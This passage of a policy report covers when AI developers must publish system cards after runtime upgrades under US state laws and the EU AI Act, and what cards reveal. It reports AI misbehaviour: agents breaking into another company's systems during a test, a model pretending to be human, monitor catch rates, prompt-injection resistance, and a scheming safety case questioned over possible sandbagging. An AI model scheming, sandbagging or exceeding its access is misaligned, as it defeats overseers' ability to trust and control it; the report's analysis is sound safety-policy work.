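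OpenAI's newer proposals focus on what happens before a release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational.

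Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. This is a sensible response to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, long before any customer was involved.

A runtime upgrade can miss both checkpoints because it involves no training run, and a model that customers already use has no further stage to reach. OpenAI says that it considers, at each stage, whether its protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". The same reasoning supports a review when a model gets a larger inference budget, which changes its capabilities, or a new tool, which changes its access. But neither proposal removes the need for a public document.

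### How companies treat modes and updates in practice

OpenAI's Pro modes, which spend more computation on each question, are its closest equivalent to Deep Think. OpenAI tests them separately only in some areas and otherwise relies on its results for the standard model. This is reasonable where extra computation is unlikely to change the results. For instance, a model that refuses to help make a poison will probably also refuse in Pro mode if the weights are the same.

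It is riskier where the standard model fails because it runs out of time or needs several attempts, as in hacking. Even there, intuition is unreliable, since Deep Think was no better at hacking than the standard mode. A company that tests a mode in only some areas should therefore say which areas it left out and why the older results still apply to them.

Companies also often add an update or an appendix to an earlier card instead of publishing a new one, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.2 and its "dots" agents. Readers then don't have to reread the same description of safeguards, and the company can publish new information quickly. An appendix also suits a runtime upgrade, because most of the original card's description of the model is still true.

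The practice works less well when the references form a chain. Recent cards for Google's Flash models, the faster and cheaper Gemini models, refer readers back through several predecessors. Suppose a third card refers to a second for its safety tests, and the second refers to a first. A reader who finds a hacking score in the first card still needs to know whether the company repeated the test on the third model, and with what budget. If the company didn't repeat it, the score describes only the first model, which may be two generations old.

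A card that reports only small differences from the previous model can make a long series of improvements look like no change. Google's rule of comparing each version with the last one it fully assessed would help if the cards followed it. Each card could name that earlier model and give the total change since then.

A company can test on schedule and still test too lightly. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. More seriously, it found that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as "best-of-N", in which a model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. But runtime upgrades use these same techniques, so tests without them are weak evidence of how a model will perform after an upgrade.

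## What does the law require in the United States and the European Union?

California requires a developer to publish a safety document when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same wording. None of the three laws specifies whether a developer can substantially modify a model without changing its weights. The European Union's Code of Practice is clearer, because it lists increased inference compute among the changes that can call for a new risk assessment. But developers send the full results to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

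### California's transparency report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It places duties on "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). A "large" frontier developer has more duties. A company is in this group if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

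The 10^26 figure covers the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but not the computation a model uses to answer questions. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 calculations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total passes 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. Selling a mode that uses a thousand times as much inference would leave the total at 8 × 10^25. A runtime upgrade therefore can't bring a smaller model under the law, however capable the model becomes. Toby Ord warned about this gap in training thresholds.

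Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to outsiders, unless the main purpose is to have them help develop or evaluate it. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

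A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- anything else it did to follow the framework for that model

A system card or model card that contains this information counts as a transparency report. SB 53 therefore requires the largest companies to publish part of a system card, but that part contains much less than the cards they already publish. Because the law requires summaries, a developer can leave out individual test scores and the inference budget behind them. The developer can also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it keeps the full version for five years and, where it can do so safely, describes what kind of material it removed and why.

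SB 53 defines catastrophic risk fairly narrowly. The model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directed the model throughout might fall outside this definition, even though hacking is the dangerous activity where extra inference most clearly helps. Companies' frameworks may cover that danger anyway, but the law might not require them to report on it.

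Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is just under 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just passes the revenue threshold, and it is trivial for Google. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the penalty provision applies only to large ones.

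The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company that had run no tests would therefore take a legal risk if it assured the public that a runtime upgrade was harmless.

### A term the legislature left undefined

The main part of California's Act does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must describe in its published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

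One company might promise a new report whenever its model's score on a dangerous-capability test rises by more than 10 percentage points. If it then doubled the number of parallel attempts and the model's hacking score rose from 30% to 45%, it would have to publish a report, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own framework. A company with a more cautious legal department might promise a new report only after further training, in which case the same upgrade would not require one.

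If a company's framework defined "substantially modified" so narrowly that almost nothing counted, the Attorney General could argue that the company had followed its framework and still broken the law. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, but they too must publish a report when they deploy a substantially modified model, so the phrase must have some meaning that doesn't depend on any company's framework.

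A company can also change its definition. It then has 30 days to publish the revised framework and a justification, so the public might learn of a narrower definition only after the release it affected. It is not clear that a statutory definition is coming. The legislature asked California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, with the first due by January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

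### Does an upgrade with unchanged weights count?

There are good textual arguments on both sides. On the narrow reading, only further training can produce a modified version of a model. The Act defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it. That total includes computation used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which suggests that lawmakers thought of modification as something like training. The Act also describes deployment as making a model available for uses that include "combination with other software". A scaffold is other software, so on this reading it isn't part of the model.

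An older California law, AB 2013, provides another argument for the narrow reading. It requires developers to publish information about their training data when they release or substantially modify a generative AI "system or service". SB 53 instead refers to modifying a model, and a court could treat the difference as deliberate.

But AB 2013 also supports the opposing view, because it defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes functionality or performance, and lists retraining and fine-tuning only as examples. If the phrase has a similar meaning in SB 53, a scaffold that makes a model much better at hacking would be a substantial modification.

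The text of SB 53 also supports the broad reading. The Act defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce outputs. That definition fits a model inside a scaffold at least as well as a file of weights. Lawmakers also defined "model weight" and could have required a report only when the weights change, but they used the term in provisions on theft and tampering. The Act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature found that the public needs "timely and accurate information" from frontier developers.

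The report's required contents support the same conclusion. Suppose a developer connects a chat model to a computer's command line so that it can install software and manage files. The weights stay the same, but the intended uses and the restrictions on use may both change, which would make the published report out of date. SB 53 doesn't separately require developers to correct an old report, so if the new version doesn't count as substantially modified, the outdated description can stay on the website.

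The narrow reading is probably stronger when a developer only raises the inference budget. Few people would call a model modified because it may now write 50 million tokens instead of 10 million. The broad reading is more convincing when the developer combines a new scaffold with new tools and sells the result under its own name, since most customers would call that a new version. Even on the broad reading, the word "substantially" would exclude the small scaffold changes that companies make all the time.

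### Deep Think under SB 53

SB 53 had been in force for six weeks when Google released the upgraded Deep Think on 12 February 2026. The argument about unchanged weights hardly matters here, because the product ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had not yet released. If training that model took more than 10^26 calculations, Google made a new or modified frontier model available to paying subscribers that day, so it had to publish a transparency report by then. Google did not publish the model card until later in February.

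Google might be able to rely on the exception for evaluation when it gave selected researchers access to Deep Think, but the exception wouldn't cover access for ordinary subscribers. Its launch announcement could have contained the basic facts the law requires, since a transparency report doesn't need a particular title. But a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, and the announcement did not mention any safety tests.

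Google has some possible defences. It does not publish the amount of computation used to train its Gemini models, so outsiders can't confirm that Gemini 3.1 Pro passes the threshold, though a leading model from a company with Google's resources may well do so. Google could also say that Gemini 3.1 Pro was an existing model with insubstantial changes. That would be hard to argue when the model's ARC-AGI-2 score had more than doubled, unless Google's framework measured changes by their effect on danger. Google's test at the time for reassessing a model referred to material increases in performance, which would not help this defence.

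On the available facts, Google probably published too late, but the case would not settle whether an upgrade made only at run time needs a report. The complaint over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex would not settle this either, since it is mainly about whether OpenAI followed its own framework.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended law closely follows California's in many respects, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois's Governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

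Both states use California's thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. They also use its phrase "substantially modified version" and, like California, leave it undefined. The table shows where they differ on points that matter for runtime upgrades.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from January 2028 |
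| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Further control over how developers apply "substantially modified" | None | A state office can make rules | An independent auditor checks compliance every year from 2028 |

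New York is the state most likely to produce a usable definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional publication requirements. The office could, for example, require a new report when a developer increases the maximum inference budget tenfold, or when a new scaffold raises a dangerous-capability score above a set level. With such a rule, developers would know before a release whether they need a new report, instead of finding out afterwards through a lawsuit.

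New York also requires slightly more from a company's framework than California does. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, including how it decides what counts as a substantial modification. California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" these matters. A single vague sentence about material changes might meet California's requirement but not New York's.

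The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether it has complied with its framework and its reporting duties. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. If a company had promised a new report for any large runtime gain and then released a much stronger mode without one, an auditor could find the omission even if no customer had noticed. The Act also calls for risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare successive versions of a model.

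The start date for the Illinois transparency report is less clear. The provision on these reports doesn't give one, so on a literal reading it applies when the Act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the framework and audit duties as starting in 2028, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) puts the transparency reporting requirements in 2028 too. The later date makes some sense, because a large developer's report must summarise assessments under a framework that Illinois doesn't require until then. But the basic report doesn't depend on a framework, and the large companies need a framework for California anyway. Given the uncertainty, a cautious developer would start reporting in 2027.

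New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a "disclosure statement" with the state. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. It doesn't describe what a model can do, so a stronger mode wouldn't require a new statement.

None of the three laws requires a report from a company that only builds a scaffold around another company's model. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California and Illinois also define frontier developers by who trained the model. A start-up could therefore sell a powerful hacking agent based on someone else's model without having to publish anything under these laws.

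### Could federal law override the states?

Cooley wrote at the end of March 2026 that the states were leading on frontier AI because there was no federal legislation. The Trump administration wants to limit state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) describes the New York law as a counterweight to the administration's National Policy Framework for AI. Congress could override a state statute and a court could strike one down, but an executive order can't repeal one. SB 53 expressly doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

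Future federal rules could replace some of the states' requirements. California and New York would let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on reporting serious incidents, but developers would still have to publish transparency reports. Illinois would let a developer comply with its whole Act by following a federal law that has equivalent incident reporting and audits, and a substantially equivalent way of dealing with catastrophic risk. These conditions don't specifically mention a public report for each release, so Illinois could accept a federal system in which developers undergo audits but publish nothing when they upgrade a model.

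Until something like that happens, the state laws matter well beyond those three states. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as a de facto national standard, since the leading developers offer their models in all three.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These include any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The European Commission can also add a model below that level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It could use this power, which the three American states lack, to cover a smaller model that becomes unusually capable at run time.

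The Act requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers must also keep technical documentation up to date, which the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request. The Act doesn't require developers to publish a system card.

The AI Act defines "substantial modification" for AI systems, mainly high-risk ones such as certain tools for hiring or credit scoring. The term covers changes that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the question is instead whether a change has altered the risks, and the Code of Practice has the most detailed guidance on that.

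The Code is voluntary. It is meant to help developers show that they comply with the Act, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *EU AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show in another way that it has met them.

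### The Model Report

Developers that sign the Code promise to prepare a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market. This report is much more demanding than California's transparency report. The developer must explain in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and give all the test results that bear on those risks. It must describe how it drew out the model's abilities in the tests and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also describe the techniques it intends to use to improve the model over the next six months.

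Two requirements make the Model Report particularly useful for runtime upgrades. The developer's assessment must include a safety margin for later improvements in capability and for abilities that its tests may have missed. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold.

The hypothetical developer described earlier had a model that was likely to reach the danger level in hacking at about $3,200 per task. Its Model Report could state that the risk is acceptable only while customers spend less than $2,000 per task. If the developer later sold a $10,000 mode, it would have to revisit its whole argument that the risk is acceptable. If the original tests had shown that the model was safe at $10,000, the developer might have nothing to update. This gives developers a reason to do the early high-budget testing that Noam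 Brown recommends.

### Which changes require an update?

A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the model's risks. One example the Code gives is a material change in the model's capabilities "through further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Another is a material change in how the model is built into AI systems, which would cover many new scaffolds.

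These examples show that, under the Code, an upgrade can require a new assessment even if the weights stay the same. American law leaves that question open. Not every increase in inference compute requires a new assessment under the Code, because the capability gain has to be material. Doubling a token budget would not count if the model's results barely changed.

Developers could still disagree about large but harmless gains. If a new mode makes a model far better at geometry but no better at anything dangerous, a developer could argue that its original case still holds. The Code's wording gives some support to a stricter view, because it lists a material change in capabilities as an example of sufficient grounds without requiring that the capabilities be dangerous. Signatories are also expected to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The developer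 in this example probably doesn't need a full update, but it should have evidence that the new mode is no better at dangerous tasks. Version 3.1 of Google's framework sets a very similar condition.

The timing depends on who made the change. If the developer deliberately changes a model and sells the new version, it must finish the risk assessment and the updated report before the release. If an outsider invents a better scaffold, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them after it learns of the problem. This distinction is sensible because a developer can't delay someone else's discovery. In either case, the developer can reuse the parts of its earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

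The public may be able to use an upgrade before the AI Office sees the updated report. A developer has five business days after approving the report to give the Office access to it. The developer can take up to 15 business days if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but in that case it must send an interim report without delay, including its reasons for going ahead.

The Code also covers gradual change. Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, even if no single change was large enough to require an update. If a company improves its scaffold a little every week, the next six-monthly update should cover the total gain. Exceptions include cases where the model's capabilities haven't changed or the company will release a more capable model within a month. The six-month rule is similar to the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026,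 but it applies to all signatories.

Between full assessments, developers must run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in their frameworks. The Code suggests basing these on factors such as time, training compute, user access or inference compute. For example, a company could promise to run quick automated hacking tests each time it raises the maximum inference compute tenfold. It could also choose trigger points unrelated to inference, but it would have to justify that choice to the AI Office.

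### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The AI Office gets the full Model Report, with redactions only where national security laws require them. Signatories commit to publishing only a summarised version of the report and its updates, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but the developer can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary if, under the Code's criteria, the model is at least as safe as a comparable one the developer has already assessed.

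Developers could read the necessity condition as requiring them to publish almost nothing or quite a lot. A developer might argue that the regulator already has the information and that telling the public adds nothing to safety. The opposing argument is that a public summary will often be necessary for a runtime upgrade, particularly when customers can choose the budget, because outside researchers and businesses that build on the model would otherwise not know how far its developer had tested it. Even a developer that accepts this argument could publish weeks after the release, because the Code sets no separate deadline for publication.

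Independent testing may give the public another source of information. Signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of a model on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to one the signatory has already assessed. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. If a new mode is the most capable version on the market, these evaluators should be able to test it and publish what they find, even if the company publishes nothing.

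The Code required Google to finish its assessment and its Model Report before offering the February 2026 Deep Think upgrade in the EU, whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was a new model or a deliberate and material change to an old one. Google's promised extra tests may have been part of that work. But the missing model card doesn't show that Google broke the Code, because Google could have sent the AI Office a full report privately that week.

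### Who has signed, and who enforces the rules?

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on Model Reports. Meta refused to sign, so it has not committed to the Code's rule on inference compute, but the AI Act still applies to its models.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, 3% is $3 billion, or 3,000 times California's maximum for one violation. But the fines are for breaking the Act, so a signatory that failed to update its Model Report would mainly lose its easiest way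 to show that it had complied.

European rules also place few duties on outside scaffold builders. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if its training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Someone who only builds a scaffold does no training, so the duty to monitor what others achieve with the model stays with the original developer.

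### How the laws apply to each kind of change

The table applies these rules to the five kinds of change, based on the wording of the laws and the Code. "Untested" marks the cases that depend on the undefined phrase in the state laws. All the answers are for models above the relevant training threshold.

| Change | California, New York and Illinois: new public report? | EU Code of Practice: new or updated Model Report? |
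|---|---|---|
| New base model | Yes, by the day of release | Yes, before release |
| Further training | Yes, if the modification is substantial | Yes, if it materially undermines the case for accepting the risks. The Code lists further post-training as an example |
| Higher inference budget | Untested. Probably not for a larger budget alone, unless the developer's framework promises a report | Same condition. The Code lists an increase in inference compute as an example |
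| Better scaffold | Untested. The case for a report is stronger if the developer sells the result as a separate mode | Same condition. The Code lists material changes in how a model is built into AI systems as an example |
| New tools or wider access | Untested. The case for a report is stronger if the intended uses or restrictions change | Same condition. The Code lists access to additional tools as an example |

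## What do system cards tell outsiders that they would not otherwise know?

Anyone with access to a released model can test its coding or mathematics, but outsiders normally can't see how it behaves without safeguards, how well the developer's monitors catch misbehaviour, or how close the developer thinks it is to a dangerous level of capability. A system card is often the only public source of this information. For example, according to Mowshowitz, Google wrote in its October 2026 documents on Gemini 4 Argon that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching Google's critical levels for cyberattacks and biological risks. Customers could not have learned this from the product because its safeguards are switched on.

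OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 shows how well its monitoring worked. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT 5.5* that an automated classifier caught 20 of 21 transcripts in which the model had seriously misbehaved, but the rate dropped to 69% when OpenAI widened the test to 63 borderline cases. The samples are small, but nobody outside the company could have produced these figures.

Supporters also expect system cards to help buyers choose products, let researchers check companies' claims, give the public a record to hold companies to, make companies finish their tests before release, and spread good tests between companies. There is good evidence that cards contain facts useful to buyers and researchers, but much less evidence that they make companies finish their tests.

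### What a buyer can learn

The GPT-5.5 card reports a drop in resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hijacks a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. This matters to businesses that want the model to read web pages or email. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on OpenAI's test, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, which is about 18 times as high.

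The results for accidental data deletion were better. Incidents had fallen by about two-thirds since GPT-5.2-Codex, and GPT-5.5 could undo the damage about half the time. A sensible customer would conclude that the model had improved but that backups were still necessary.

The injection result would be more useful if OpenAI had explained exactly what it measured. Mowshowitz also thinks a test on which a model can score 99.8% is too easy to be realistic. A buyer learns that resistance probably got worse, but not how often an attack would succeed against the buyer's own system.

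Some indirect evidence suggests that business customers want this kind of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. On average, the four that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. One explanation is that businesses that build products on a model take on some of its risks, so they ask for more assurance. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39 out of 100, so selling to businesses doesn't guarantee openness.

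### An outside check of a published safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. An ordinary system card usually gives test results and a verdict, but it gives less of the reasoning that connects them than a safety case does.

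Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and had at least a basic awareness of its own situation. The company then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument with Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They broke the argument into claims and evidence, looked for doubts that could defeat each step, and mapped how the model could cause harm. They then wrote three counter-arguments, which challenged Google DeepMind's reliance on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the product but not the company's processes.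 Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

The reviewers found the scope of the safety case unclear. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 employees. It also didn't specify whether the "model" included scaffolds, memory and tools. This matters for runtime upgrades because an argument about a bare model may not hold once the model has a better scaffold.

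The reviewers also disputed Google DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both errors got past ordinary controls without anyone hiding them. These examples weaken the claim but don't refute it, because both incidents were accidents, while the safety case concerns a model that deliberately works against its developers. Knight Capital's loss is also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

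The tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed. They only weakly supported the more important claim that the model lacked the abilities in real use. One reason is that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

The reviewers judged the safety case as if Google had relied on it to deploy the model, but they could not tell whether it had or whether the paper was only exploratory research. Some of the analysis they found missing may exist inside the company. They praised Google DeepMind for presenting its argument unusually clearly and making its tests public, and they thought the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. Still, the reviewers, a small team working mostly from public documents, found problems that affect what the company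 can claim, which they could not have done if Google had only announced that the model was safe.

### Published claims as a record

Outsiders can ask whether a company has kept its public promises. An earlier study that Wan and colleagues cite found that 11 of 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protected their models' weights from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of the 13 companies disclosed such measures. The two groups of companies are different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Wan and colleagues report that some companies published the information because they were asked to for the index.

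System cards add more specific claims to the record. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI wrote that the model could not, without human help, develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems. OpenAI defines a model that can do this as Critical in cybersecurity. If a researcher later gets GPT-5.5 to do it, OpenAI would find it hard to deny that it had ruled the danger out.

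### Do cards make companies finish their tests?

In theory, a company that must publish its test results on release day must finish the tests by then. But only 4 of the 13 companies in the index both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

A company can also test a model on time but publish the card late. Google said it had done this with Gemini 2.5 Pro when Fortune asked about the missing card. OpenAI published its GPT-5.5 card on time, but with some work unfinished. It reported that the model pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often than its predecessor. OpenAI thought false alarms in its measurements might explain the increase and said it planned to investigate. Mowshowitz argues that a developer that lacks time to check its test should assume the worst until it has checked.

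In that case, readers at least learned from the card that a question was still open, but the card did not make OpenAI answer it before release. A card could still serve as a deadline inside a company, but outsiders would rarely see this effect because companies don't usually announce that an incomplete test delayed a release.

### The same test in three reports

In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported results on versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. An outside organisation, SecureBio, wrote the test, so system cards may not be the reason all three companies used it. But the cards do let each company see which tests its rivals use and how they use them.

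Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) show in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* how much the details of an evaluation matter. OpenAI used a version of one benchmark in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and on that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have thought o3 was no better than o1 at this task, but its score on the harder version was about a quarter higher.

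OpenAI published its report before SecureBio recommended the harder version, so it was not trying to hide the improvement. Outsiders could find the problem because OpenAI stated which format it used.

Mowshowitz would like every leading developer to run all the tests that any of them runs. That would be expensive, but it would let readers compare models directly and make it harder for a company to choose only tests that suit its model.

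### What the three reports left out

Reed and colleagues used a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), to assess OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers details such as how many questions a test has, who graded the answers, which safeguards were active and how human experts performed. Two analysts independently checked most of the tests against the standard. The whole team settled disagreements and showed its assessments to the companies.

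The table gives the best result for any one test in each report, counting criteria that the company met at least partly.

| Report | Criteria met at least partly | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each company could improve by copying what the others already did. None of the reports met the other seven. One of the seven is a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, which readers need to judge whether a runtime upgrade goes beyond what the company tested.

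Google's report also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see from its chart that the model was somewhat better than the last one, but not that it could match human experts. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version.

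This study covers only three reports, all from companies that were already among the most open. It also graded how the companies reported their tests, not whether the tests were any good, so a company could meet every criterion by describing a badly designed test in detail.

### What 13 companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more companies and many more subjects, from training data to energy use. Seven companies described their own practices, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two researchers independently scored each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could respond before the scores became final.

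Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024. The researchers changed many of the indicators and made some of them stricter, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies became much more secretive. But some companies did stop disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

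Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only IBM published a risk test that outsiders could reproduce. Three companies (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell how much of a score comes from memory. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue the company.

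Companies disclosed least about their training data, and a legal duty had not yet changed that by March 2026. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of this data, but Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Four of the five summaries they found passed their assessment, including some from small open-source teams, so the requirement is manageable.

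### Why two studies disagreed about xAI

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated some companies very differently from the Stanford index. It used three language models to judge the public documentation of 50 AI models, with each point decided by majority vote. The judging cost less than $3 in total. xAI scored about 80%, compared with 14 out of 100 in the Stanford index, where it was joint lowest.

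The studies measured different things, so anyone who cites a transparency score should say what it measures. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks for safety tests and severe risks, and scored documentation on whether it covered a subject in detail. The Stanford index gives about a third of its marks for data, computation and other resources used to build a model, where xAI disclosed very little. The studies may also have examined different Grok models, and an automated judge may give marks more readily than a researcher.

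The largest gaps in the automated study were in safety. Tests of deception were worth four points per model, or 200 across the 50 models, and the models lost 148 of those points. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, and 116 of 200 on child safety.

Mamirov and colleagues also looked at the documentation of five leading models and 100 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. This makes it hard for both people and software to search cards systematically.

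Mamirov and colleagues write that large improvements in capability rarely lead to updated documentation, although they don't give a count. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for fuller system cards, most system cards focus on the model and leave out the parts around it, such as access controls, logging and limits on use. A reader who doesn't know what originally surrounded the model can't tell what a runtime upgrade has changed.

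### Five companies compared

The table combines the two studies. The second column describes what each company emphasised in its documentation in late 2025, according to Mamirov and colleagues. The percentages are the share of the Stanford index's indicators on risks and on built-in model safeguards that each company met. They mostly refer to slightly older models.

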